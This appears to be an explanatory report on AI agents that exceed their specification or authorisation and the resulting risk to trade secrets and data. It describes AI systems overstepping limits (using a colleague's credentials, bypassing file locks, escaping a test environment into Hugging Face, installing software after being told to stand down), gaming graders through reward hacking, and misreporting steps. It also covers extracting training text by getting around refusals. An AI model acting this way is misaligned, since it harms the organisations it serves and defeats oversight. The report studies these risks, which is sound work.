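# Machine learning systems that act beyond their specification: the risk to trade secrets and confidential data

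## What it means for a system to exceed its specification, and what it can expose

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples and scores instead of following rules that a programmer wrote for each case. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are machine learning systems, and companies now connect them to email, file stores and business software. Some of what a model does there will fall outside what its developer (the company that built it) designed or what its operator (the organisation that deploys it and gives it access) permitted. If the model can also reach confidential information, a price list or a password can end up with someone who has no right to it.

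A conventional payroll program contains written rules for everything it does. If it deducts the wrong tax, an engineer can find the faulty line and correct it. Large programs still surprise the people who maintain them, but the code is a full record of the rules that a patient reader can work through. A trained model has no such record. During training, an algorithm makes small changes to billions of numbers, called weights, so that the model's outputs come closer to the examples or earn higher scores. Nobody wrote the resulting weights, and nobody can yet translate them into a list of rules. There is no line that means "keep the price file secret", so a developer who wants that behaviour has to train for it, ask for it in instructions, and then test whether the model complies.

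OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI trains its models towards this specification but acknowledges in the same text that its released models do not yet fully match it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that combines the document with instructions from OpenAI, from the developers who build on its models and from users. The specification of a working product is therefore the published text plus whatever the developer and the user have typed.

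Checking whether a model follows its specification is hard. OpenAI has published a set of test prompts for this, but warns that the set is small given the breadth of the specification. At publication the prompts covered only text conversations, and OpenAI used other, internal tests for models that act through tools. The published set therefore doesn't show outsiders how systems that can open files and send messages behave. Other developers have the same difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which over 100 experts contributed, says in a passage quoted by Computer Weekly that the behaviour of general-purpose models is often difficult to predict, "even for developers". It adds that, for most risks, systematic data on how often AI causes harm, and how severe that harm is, remain limited.

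People argued over how much this matters long before language models existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it, and held that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His evidence was a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, played markedly better than the man who had programmed it. He worried most that people may come to understand what a machine did only long after it has done it. He also anticipated what engineers now call reward hacking, with the example of a war machine that wins on points while ruining the country it serves.

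Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that beat him, replied to Wiener in the same journal four months later. He argued that a machine has no will, that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" apart from the occasional malfunction, and that any intentions it appears to have belong to the programmer or follow from rules the programmer set (Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). According to Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, Samuel later accepted that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of its maker, but thought the chance of anyone building one was about the same as that of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, still called Wiener's fears largely unjustified.

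Samuel's account of his program supports Wiener's position more than his own. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* reports experiments in which Samuel gave the program the rules of the game, a sense of direction and a list of factors that might matter. He did not know how much each factor should count, or whether it should count for or against a move. The program worked that out in 8 to 10 hours of play. Everything did start with Samuel, but he could not have written down the result beforehand. The two men were answering different questions, since Samuel was concerned with where a machine's behaviour comes from and Wiener with whether anyone can foresee it. Keeping a secret depends on foresight, though Samuel's question returns in court, where somebody has to answer for what the machine did. Foresight has also become harder since 1960, because the developer of a language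 model does not supply the list of factors.

### Three boundaries

Discussions of AI systems "going beyond their limits" often conflate three limits that can fail separately: capability, specification and authorisation. Capability is what a system can do with its training, tools and access. Specification is what the developer designed it to do and not do, in documents, training targets and instructions. Authorisation is what someone entitled to give permission has allowed the system to access or do. Authorisation can be much narrower than capability. For example, an office assistant whose login opens every folder on a server may have permission to use only two.

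A system can exceed the abilities its makers expected while staying within its assigned task and authorized access. Samuel's checkers program did this. It outplayed him, but it was still playing checkers, as he had designed it to, on a machine he was entitled to use.

A model can violate its specification without breaching confidentiality. Suppose a developer trains a model never to display passwords in a chat, but the model displays one when the administrator who owns it asks. The training has failed, but the only person who saw the password was entitled to it.

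Authorisation can also fail on its own, and this failure is the hardest to notice. *Position* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper on how to define security for AI agents, describes a hypothetical legal research assistant that helps a lawyer on Monday with a brief involving a witness whose identity is under seal. On Friday a lawyer from a different case team asks the assistant about precedents, and it mentions the witness. If the developer built the assistant's memory to carry useful facts between sessions, the system has worked as designed. But nobody authorised it to tell the second lawyer about the witness, and to that lawyer the answer just looks helpful.

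Permission applies to single actions as well as whole tasks. In another of their hypothetical cases, an agent told to free up storage space deletes the production database. The agent is still pursuing its assigned goal and is technically able to delete the database, but its permission to free up space did not cover doing so. In the broad sense, a departure from specification is behaviour outside either the specification or the authorisation, whatever the cause and whether or not anyone intended it.

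An observer usually cannot tell from an action alone whether it was authorised. One member of Siu's team went through all 45 attack tasks in two widely used security tests for agents and came up with an ordinary reason a user might request each one. For example, sending a customer's passport and bank details to an outside email address counts as theft in the test, but a travel agent does the same when a client needs a visa. The reasons rest on one person's judgement, and some are more likely than others, but the argument needs only one plausible reason per task.

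Zhang and Jiang (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *Owner-Harm*, a preprint about agents that damage the organisations deploying them. Their safety filter caught all 176 harmful scenarios in a benchmark of generic crimes such as malware writing, but only 4 of 27 in a second benchmark, where the harm came from ordinary tools such as email and bank transfers. Part of the gap came from the filter itself. A general-purpose language model with no special rules scored about the same on both benchmarks (62.7% and 59.3%), so Zhang and Jiang blame rules they had written around particular tools. Even so, that model missed about four in ten of the attacks that used ordinary tools.

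### A purchasing assistant

Suppose a manufacturer that buys parts from many suppliers sets up an AI assistant to help its purchasing staff. The assistant reads staff email, suppliers' web pages, and a secret price file that records what the company pays each supplier and the most it would pay. It can also send email.

This assistant is an agent, which is an AI model that is connected to tools and takes several steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Its model is a reasoning model, which its developer trained to work through intermediate steps in text before it answers or acts. In practice, people use "autonomous reasoning" to mean this combination. For example, an employee types that the company needs a cheaper source of bearings by the end of the month. From that goal, the model generates the steps, and the assistant might search old emails for the last order, open the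 price file, read three suppliers' pages, compare them and write to the most promising one.

Suppose one of those steps is to tell the supplier what a rival charges, because buyers who mention a competing offer often get a discount. This makes sense as bargaining, but it also discloses part of the price file. The disclosure requires only that the model produced a step nobody had reviewed, not that the model is conscious, wants anything or means any harm.

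The assistant needs credentials to do its work. These are the passwords, keys or tokens that prove to a computer system that their holder may enter. They increase the damage if something goes wrong, because an outsider who gains control of the assistant gains access to everything they open, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments* (2026). Engineers often run untested software in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems and the internet. A fully closed sandbox would make the purchasing assistant useless, since its job is to read the web and write to people outside the company.

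Mishcon de Reya also describes a rule of thumb, the Rule of Two, that shows why this modest tool deserves attention. An agent should hold no more than two of these powers in one session:

- reading material that outsiders wrote
- reaching sensitive systems or private data
- changing things or communicating with the outside world

The purchasing assistant has all three. In that case the firm recommends human approval or another reliable check on the agent's actions, rather than letting it run alone. It adds that agents can also cause problems without an attacker, by misunderstanding instructions or making mistakes.

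Arrangements like this one are common enough to worry about, though nobody has a good count of them. Mishcon de Reya cites a scan by the security company Bitdefender that found more than 135,000 copies of the personal-assistant agent OpenClaw exposed on the public internet, many with default settings. Mishcon de Reya also reports that employees experiment with such agents at work, often without a security review. It is unknown how many of the exposed copies could reach a company's confidential files.

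### What can leak, and why it rarely comes back

A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Courts break this definition into separate tests. The price file, one of several kinds of information at stake, would be a typical example.

| Information | At the manufacturer | What the owner can do after a leak |
|---|---|---|
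| Trade secrets | The price file; a production recipe | Very little. Prices go out of date, a good recipe may not |
| Source code | The software that runs the production line | Repair weaknesses that a reader of the code could exploit |
| Credentials | The password to a supplier's ordering site | Replace them, then look for what the holder did in the meantime |
| Personal data | Employees' bank details and birth dates | Warn people and change account numbers; birth dates stay the same |
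| Model weights | The assistant's own model, if the company hosts it | Almost nothing, because a copy runs without the owner's help |

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model on other computers, away from the owner's monitoring and safeguards. The weights may also retain passages from the training data, so copying them could expose other people's secrets.

Zhang and Jiang describe incidents for several of these categories, relying on other people's reports. The security firm PromptArmor disclosed in August 2024 that an attacker could make Slack's AI assistant reveal access tokens from private channels. Another firm, Zenity, showed that a malicious calendar invitation could make Microsoft 365 Copilot forward sensitive emails to outsiders. In both cases researchers showed that a leak was possible, which is weaker evidence than a known theft. Zhang and Jiang also mention client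 lists, merger talks and details of a company's internal network. The actual exposures they cite include an unauthorised forum post by a Meta agent in March 2026. In their example of leaked source code, Samsung employees pasted the company's semiconductor code into ChatGPT in April 2023. This put the code in another company's hands without any misbehaviour by the chatbot.

Passwords are the exception in the table, because their owner can change them and make the old ones worthless. Most other leaks are hard to undo because the information has been copied. When a price file leaks, the company still has the original, so it may not notice. Even if the recipient returns a copy or promises to delete it, the company has no sure way to find out whether others exist. The recipient also cannot unlearn the prices. A court can order one competitor not to use them, but that order does little about everyone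 else who has seen them.

Agents make the delay worse because they can send a message in a second and, as Mishcon de Reya notes, often process sensitive information without leaving an audit trail. This is Wiener's timing problem in an office. A manager who reads the outgoing mail the next morning can correct the assistant's instructions, but by then the supplier already knows its rival's prices.

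### Four routes

Confidential information can leak through an AI system in four ways, and the purchasing assistant is vulnerable to all of them. If its model was trained on old price files, it may repeat them to someone who never had access to them. It may disclose data it has permission to read to someone who lacks that permission, as it did when it quoted one supplier's price to another. It may enter a system it has no permission to enter, perhaps with a password it found in an employee's email. Finally, it may fall for prompt injection, in which it obeys an instruction that an outsider planted in a supplier's web page. This is the only one of the four that requires a malicious outsider.

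## How training and long tasks produce behaviour nobody specified

No attacker caused the purchasing assistant to quote one supplier's price to another, and nobody at the manufacturer had told it to disclose anything. Behaviour like that has several possible sources. A developer's scoring system can reward it by accident. Training can teach a model to keep going when it should stop, and what a model learns on one narrow task can carry over to unrelated ones. A system that starts a long job within its limits can also exceed them partway through. Researchers have measured all of these, mostly in artificial tests, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

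### Reward hacking

Developers train reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (usually a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The score the grader gives is the measured reward, which can differ from the intended reward, the score the attempt deserves given everything the developer cares about. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high measured reward without earning the intended one.

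Suppose the purchasing assistant's developer asks it, in training, to find last year's price for a certain bearing. The price is in a file that the assistant's account can't open, but an old email in the practice mailbox happens to contain a colleague's password that would open the file. The grader only compares the assistant's answer with the correct price.

| What the assistant does | Measured reward | Intended reward |
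|---|---|---|
| Reports that the file is unavailable | 0 | 1 |
| Uses the colleague's password and gives the price | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the assistant first uses the password in 2 attempts out of 100, so that the odds are 1 to 49, and each round of training doubles those odds. After six rounds they are 64 to 49, and the assistant uses the password 57% of the time. After ten rounds they are 1,024 to 49, or 95%. Real algorithms don't double the odds exactly, but they also raise them as long as the assistant occasionally tries the password.

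The obvious fixes have drawbacks. If a reviewer catches the borrowed password in a fraction *c* of attempts and scores those −1, the average score for using it is (1 − *c*) − *c*, or 1 − 2*c*. This is higher than the 0 for an honest report unless the reviewer catches at least half the attempts. The developer could instead give the honest report a 1, but then the assistant would also score 1 for declaring any file unavailable, including files it could have found with some effort.

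OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes cases of this kind from the company's own training runs. OpenAI published it after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the setup that let it reach the hidden program, then copied the program and submitted it. The grader gave it a positive reward, so training reinforced the behaviour. In a company, the same steps would amount to stealing source code. OpenAI reviewed its models' reasoning text and found that cheating rose over the training runs that led to the incident. Most of the cheating was looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI admits that the boundary between cheating and acceptable shortcuts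 is hard to draw, since developers often want an agent to find shortcuts.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) reports the closest published test to the password example. Lim and Neo cut off 100 real sessions between programmers and coding agents partway, then had a second model play the user and supply the results of the agent's commands. In one scenario, the agent must submit some code but its own credential fails, and a nearby file contains a named colleague's working credential. Three recent models each used the colleague's credential in between 1 and 6 of the 100 runs. In some runs the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the credential, so the rate among agents that found it must be higher. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that switching accounts "might be risky" and then switched. When the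 user objected, it used the colleague's account again to close the request.

Other tests give very different rates of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reported rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, and judges classed 57.1% of results as reward hacking, ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The tests set different tasks and counted different things, so the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 doesn't show a sudden change between versions. Nor does either test show how often a model will cheat in an office.

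Better models seem to cheat less on a fixed set of tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that cheating fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, but couldn't rule out that it had only moved to harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on three puzzle games at five levels of difficulty, and for most models and games the cheating rate rose with difficulty. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on twenty coding tasks and concluded that recent Claude models no longer show the cheating that users had reported earlier. But more of the eight models tended to try cheating on tasks at the edge of what they could solve. Operators usually give better models harder work, which may bring the cheating back.

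### Persistence when blocked

A model that gives up at the first error message is of little use, so developers reward models for working through obstacles. In its report, OpenAI treats this persistence as valuable but also as one of the causes of the break-in. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. Models had made many attempts at 198 of these without solving them, and some may be impossible. The agents had improvised a message board on a shared software server, where they traded requests and findings. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% came from those 198, which makes an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join in when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Hard tasks take longer, so these figures don't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of time.

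Training had rewarded similar behaviour before the break-in. OpenAI told one agent to publish a post on a practice social media site and make the post's "updated" time show a particular value. The site had no function for setting the time, so the agent explored its environment and discovered that its browser ran with full control over the machine. It used that control to give itself access to the relevant process, changed the time, and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased over one of the training runs behind the model that drove the break-in.

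Some of these tasks were impossible only by accident. In May 2026, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but OpenAI had blocked its internet access. The agent tried and failed to break through the software server to reach the documents. OpenAI tries to repair broken tasks, but at the scale it trains, it can't guarantee that every problem has a legitimate solution. If the grader rewards whatever works, each broken task gives the agent practice in getting around controls.

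Lim and Neo cite a report by Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, that the model shows "excessive proactiveness". Moonshot similarly thinks this may come from training on long tasks. Both companies diagnosed the behaviour after it appeared. Training the same model with and without these rewards would give better evidence than reviewing old logs.

Independent experiments at least confirm the behaviour. *Breaking Bad* (2026) describes experiments with coding tasks that are impossible because their tests contradict one another. Models often deleted the failing test or wrote code that just returned the expected answer, despite explicit instructions against it. The researchers also found a pattern in the models' internal activity that corresponds to a task going badly, and this pattern built up before the cheating began.

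Lim and Neo tested persistence by asking an agent to add a feature that required changing a read-only file. The three models got around the restriction in 87 to 94 of 100 runs, and in one run Kimi K3 tried six different methods. In another run, GPT-5.6 Terra found that a special flag protected the file, cleared the flag, and described the step as restoring permission. It never mentioned this to the user again. A manager reading that log would probably take the step for a routine repair.

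This evidence does not suggest that more capable models persist less. OpenAI describes the model that did most of the damage as highly capable, and longer reasoning made things worse.

### Generalisation from narrow training

Training can also change behaviour in situations it never covered. OpenAI trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes this is why agents started leaving notes for each other in places not meant for communication. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

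In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case computer code with security flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. A copy fine-tuned on secure code didn't behave this way, so fine-tuning alone can't explain it.

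The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, compared with 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein then ran the experiment on a larger scale. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and had each model complete them. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. They measured the gap in scores between a model fine-tuned on insecure code and the same model fine-tuned on secure code. GPT-4o again showed the effect. Only two of 12 openly available models showed it in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Three others showed it in one run. Larger models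 were more susceptible (a correlation of 0.67), and models that started out better behaved deteriorated more, so on this evidence choosing a larger or better-behaved model gives no protection.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned the coding task before the wider damage appeared, so in five of the seven affected runs, stopping the training early avoided the damage while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. This protection was less reliable against prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 held up about as well as its secure-code counterpart, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained version. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work on three other mitigations that reduced the behaviour, though particular cues, some of them harmless-looking, could still trigger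 it.

Experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found it more brittle than earlier papers implied. A handful of good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this effect depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go back and forth between good and bad behaviour. Domingues and colleagues add that published rates of misalignment shift with the choice of questions, judge and cut-off, and may mix misalignment with loss of ability. They tested eight models on 13 training sets with 3,202 test items, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways.

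For confidential data, the kind of misbehaviour matters more than the overall rate. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice gave harmful recommendations. Neither their eight categories of behaviour nor Schreiber and Goldstein's eight include leaking a secret. A manufacturer that fine-tunes its purchasing assistant on its own records should test it for disclosure afterwards, because nobody has established how likely fine-tuning is to cause it. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a finding that fine-tuning on harmless examples of reward hacking can lead to broader misbehaviour, so the causes may reinforce one another.

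### Drift during a long task

A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, but its behaviour can still change because each step depends on the text that has built up so far. Researchers call it goal drift when an agent moves away from the goal its operator set. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift with a simulated investment fund. The operator's instructions gave the agent a goal, such as maximising profit. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent then received news articles and stakeholder emails that argued for the opposite goal, cutting emissions, but never ordered it to switch.

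Each stock served one of two goals, which made drift easy to score. An agent that puts 80% of its budget into the right group of stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure has a drift score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, out of a maximum of 1. All four models drifted. With a plain statement of the profit goal, they scored between 0.51 and 0.93, while agents that had to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Stating the goal more emphatically reduced drift substantially. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, the short chunks of text that models process.

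In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models. In the original setup, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed practically no drift over 30 steps. They then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps and had a newer model take over with that history in its context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift. Some models identified the correct goal but failed to act on it fully, for instance by buying the right stocks without selling the wrong ones. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resistant across all the variations. Companies create much the same situation when they switch models in the middle of a job or let a cheap model hand work to an expensive one.

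Drift is harder to measure cleanly in a real deployment than in a simulated fund. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) documents an incident at a university lab that ran six AI agents. The lead researcher asked two of them to assess a piece of software. The main agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, recommended installing it immediately. The second agent, assigned to oversight, objected. The researcher sided with the objection, and the main agent acknowledged an instruction to stand down.

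Six hours later the researcher forwarded a social media thread about the same software, for discussion. When asked for the day's insights, the agent presented the software as the solution to a real problem in the lab's systems. The researcher said "continué", by which he meant "keep talking". The agent replied "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and began in the same turn. When the installer prompted for confirmation, the agent reran it with an option that skips the prompt. This added 107 components and overwrote the lab's register of existing components. The agent then installed a package system-wide and tried a command that needed administrator rights, which the system refused. About twelve minutes after the conversation began, the researcher told it to stop.

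The agent had no access to email or cloud accounts, but Cuadros and Maiga think it would probably have set up credentials for them next. The oversight agent found the machine-wide package 18 hours later but missed everything else, which a forensic review found days afterwards.

Cuadros and Maiga use the term "ambient persuasion" for ordinary content that precedes an unauthorised action without anyone intending to manipulate the agent. They call the term provisional. One case can't show that the forwarded thread caused anything, and the agent had favoured the software from the start. One case also can't show how often such incidents happen, though the agent had run for about two weeks with the same access and no comparable incident in the logs.

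### The model or its surroundings

The lab's agent had conflicting instructions to ask before doing anything uncertain and to be resourceful before asking. It had unrestricted access to the command line, and no rule covered installing software. A reader could blame the lab for that, but could also blame the model for acknowledging a clear refusal and then acting against it.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that an agent's surroundings are to blame for its overreach. The researchers gave coding agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder that contained rubbish files and the only copy of some passwords, and counted actions that exceeded the permission the job implied. Each of 500 scenarios came in two versions, differing only in whether the instructions spelled out what the agent was allowed to do. On paired scenarios, Claude Code exceeded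 its permission in 0.0% of runs when they did and 17.1% when they did not. The software around the model mattered even more. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, had overreach rates of 0.2% to 4.5%, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for three products that let the agent carry on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on which product it ran in.

OpenAI reports an even larger effect. Running its models with the instructions and software that customers get could reduce their tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. These are OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, and the company has an interest in showing that customers were never at risk, but the results are consistent with Qu's findings.

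The evidence for the opposing view comes from models that broke explicit instructions. Lim and Neo reran the locked-file scenario with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the lock completely, which suggests that they had earlier treated it as a fault. Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 runs, and in one of them its reasoning text described the rule as a hard constraint that it needed to work around. In *BAITBENCH*, a similar instruction lowered reward hacking by only 6.2 percentage points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 8.3 points more often with it. Qu and colleagues found differences of up to 15.9 points between models running in the same product.

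Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, attribute some failures in recent incidents to the model, some to the system around it and some to both. They quote the reasoning of an OpenAI agent before the Hugging Face break-in, which noted that the exploit was out of scope and added, "task impossible. Peers doing it. We should continue." They also describe a more ordinary case, reported by ABC News in Australia, in which a man asked his personal agent whether it could move him up a gym waiting list, and it cancelled the booking of the person at the front. The gym's software should have refused the cancellation, but the agent also did something a considerate person wouldn't have tried.

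The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what an agent should work out for itself. An operator can fix behaviour that stops once somebody states the limit, but if it continues, only the developer can fix it, through training. By that test, GPT-5.6 Terra's lock-breaking was mostly a problem of missing instructions, while some of Kimi K3's was a defect in the model. The test understates the models' faults, however, because users rarely list what is off limits. *SNARE* (2026) tested four combinations of agent and model by asking them to move a database to a new format. All four copied live passwords into files on disk, which few people would think to forbid in advance. Anyone who later received those files could read the passwords.

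Written rules also have gaps. In one Kimi K3 run, the agent quoted the rule protecting a file, left that file alone, and made its change in a different file. A rule against opening the price file wouldn't stop the purchasing assistant from using an old email that quotes the prices.

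## Models that repeat confidential or protected training data

Training the purchasing assistant's model on old price files can leave the prices in its weights. Anyone who can query the model may then be able to get it to repeat them, even if the assistant has no access to the files.

### Why models store passages as well as patterns

A language model is trained to predict the next token of a text, and each adjustment to its weights makes the correct token slightly more probable. General patterns are usually enough for this. A model that has seen many invoices can predict that a number follows the words "account no.", but no general pattern predicts which number. Training can make those particular digits more probable only by storing them in the weights, and it does so through the same adjustments that teach the model grammar.

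Carlini and colleagues called this unintended memorisation in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). They found that models often pick up rare details unrelated to their task while they are still improving at that task. Engineers normally stop training when errors on unseen text start to rise, but by then the model has already memorised the details. Stopping early therefore gives little protection against memorisation, although it prevented much of the wider misbehaviour in Schreiber and Goldstein's fine-tuning experiments.

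*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that repetition and model size both make memorisation more likely. It also cites a finding that, among similar languages, models tend to memorise more of the ones with less training text. A company's secrets are often both rare and repeated. A supplier's price appears nowhere on the public web, yet it may appear forty times in the company's email, because every reply quotes the message before it.

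*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise from 0.1% to 10% of their training sequences. At those rates, a model trained on a million passages of company text would memorise between 1,000 and 100,000 of them. An overall rate can't show whether the memorised passages include a particular document, such as a price file.

### Measuring what a model has stored

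Extractable memorisation is the part of a model's stored text that people can get it to reproduce, word for word or nearly so. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), researchers usually test for it by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage of known training text and checking whether it continues with exactly the other 50 (about 38 words).

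A failed test doesn't show that a passage is absent from the model, because chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random. A passage with probability *p* of coming out on one attempt will come out at least once in *n* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance on each attempt, for example, it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a thousand attempts. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* reports that tests using only the model's most likely next token at each step miss large amounts of extractable text.

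A test for memorisation can succeed even if the model hasn't memorised the text. A chatbot will repeat a text that a user pastes in and asks for again, whether or not it trained on that text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that realistic tests are also wrongly treated as proof of memorisation, and that researchers should run their procedure on comparable text from outside the training data as well. If the success rates match, the procedure hasn't demonstrated memorisation. In the paper's example, Meta's Llama 2 13B may well have memorised a Wayne Gretzky quotation, but success with the procedure used couldn't prove it.

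Developers can measure memorisation more directly, because they control the training data and can see the probability the model gives to any text. Carlini's team planted random strings, called canaries, in the training data and then checked how highly the trained model ranked each one among all the strings it could have been. Their measure is called exposure:

exposure(*s*) = log₂|*R*| − log₂ rank(*s*)

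Here *R* is the set of possible secrets, |*R*| is its size, and rank(*s*) is the true secret's position when the possibilities are sorted from most to least likely under the model. If the manufacturer's account number with a supplier has nine digits, there are 10⁹ possibilities, and log₂(10⁹) is about 29.9. If the model ranks the true number first, the second term is log₂(1) = 0 and the exposure is 29.9 bits, the maximum. If the model ranks it 1,000th, the exposure is about 19.9 bits, and an outsider who knew the ranking would need 1,000 guesses instead of hundreds of millions. A number the model never saw would rank halfway down the list on average, for an exposure of about 1 bit.

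According to *The Secret Sharer*, measuring exposure often takes only a few dozen lines of code, and Google has routinely used it to check Smart Compose, which suggests ways to finish sentences in emails. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies the idea to models that predict people's movements, so the problem isn't confined to text. Outsiders who can only chat with a model can't compute exposure because they don't see the full ranking.

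### Whole books from commercial chatbots

Outsiders have had to rely on extracting training text from the models themselves. In 2021, Carlini and others recovered hundreds of verbatim passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to output training text, including one passage of slightly over 4,000 characters, the longest they recovered. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B, but they had the model's weights and could control how it chose each token.

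In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether books could be extracted from four commercial models through their ordinary paid interfaces. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they gave each model the opening sentence or two of a book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers got around their refusals.

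The researchers compared the output with the real book and counted only long, near-exact passages in the right order, with a minimum of 100 words. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Needed to get around refusals | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of asking for more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
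| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers tuned the settings separately for each model, so the rows don't rank the models by risk. GPT-4.1's figure is low because the model refused at the end of the first chapter. It sometimes refused a request and later granted an identical one.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. For most other books, the figure was 10% or less. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and none could continue even its opening. This supports their claim that the models produced the long passages from memory.

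These books are an extreme case, because Ahmed and colleagues chose mostly titles that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised, and copies and quotations of famous novels are all over the web. Developers have since released newer flagship models, so the percentages don't describe today's products. But even the 4% from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words, which is longer than many price files.

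An outsider seeking a trade secret also lacks two things the researchers had, the opening of the text and an original to check the output against. When GPT-4.1 failed to reproduce *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote new scenes with the right characters and a similar plot. A competitor who got a plausible price list out of a chatbot would have trouble telling whether it was genuine. A password is easier to verify, because anyone can try to log in with it.

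### Company data typed into chatbots

Company secrets are unlikely to appear in a model's training data as often as Harry Potter, but employees may supply them. In January 2023, Business Insider reported that an Amazon lawyer had warned staff not to enter confidential information into ChatGPT, because OpenAI might use it for training. The lawyer said she had already seen answers that closely resembled internal Amazon material. That is weak evidence of a leak through training, because ChatGPT had been released only weeks earlier and OpenAI said its base model had finished training in early 2022. Programmers solving the same problem also often write similar code, and the report included no comparison with text the model couldn't have seen.

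It is clearer what Samsung's employees entered a few months later. Korean press reports described three incidents within about 20 days. Two involved semiconductor code, and the third involved a meeting record that an employee wanted turned into minutes. The reports don't show that a model memorised any of this material or that another customer saw it.

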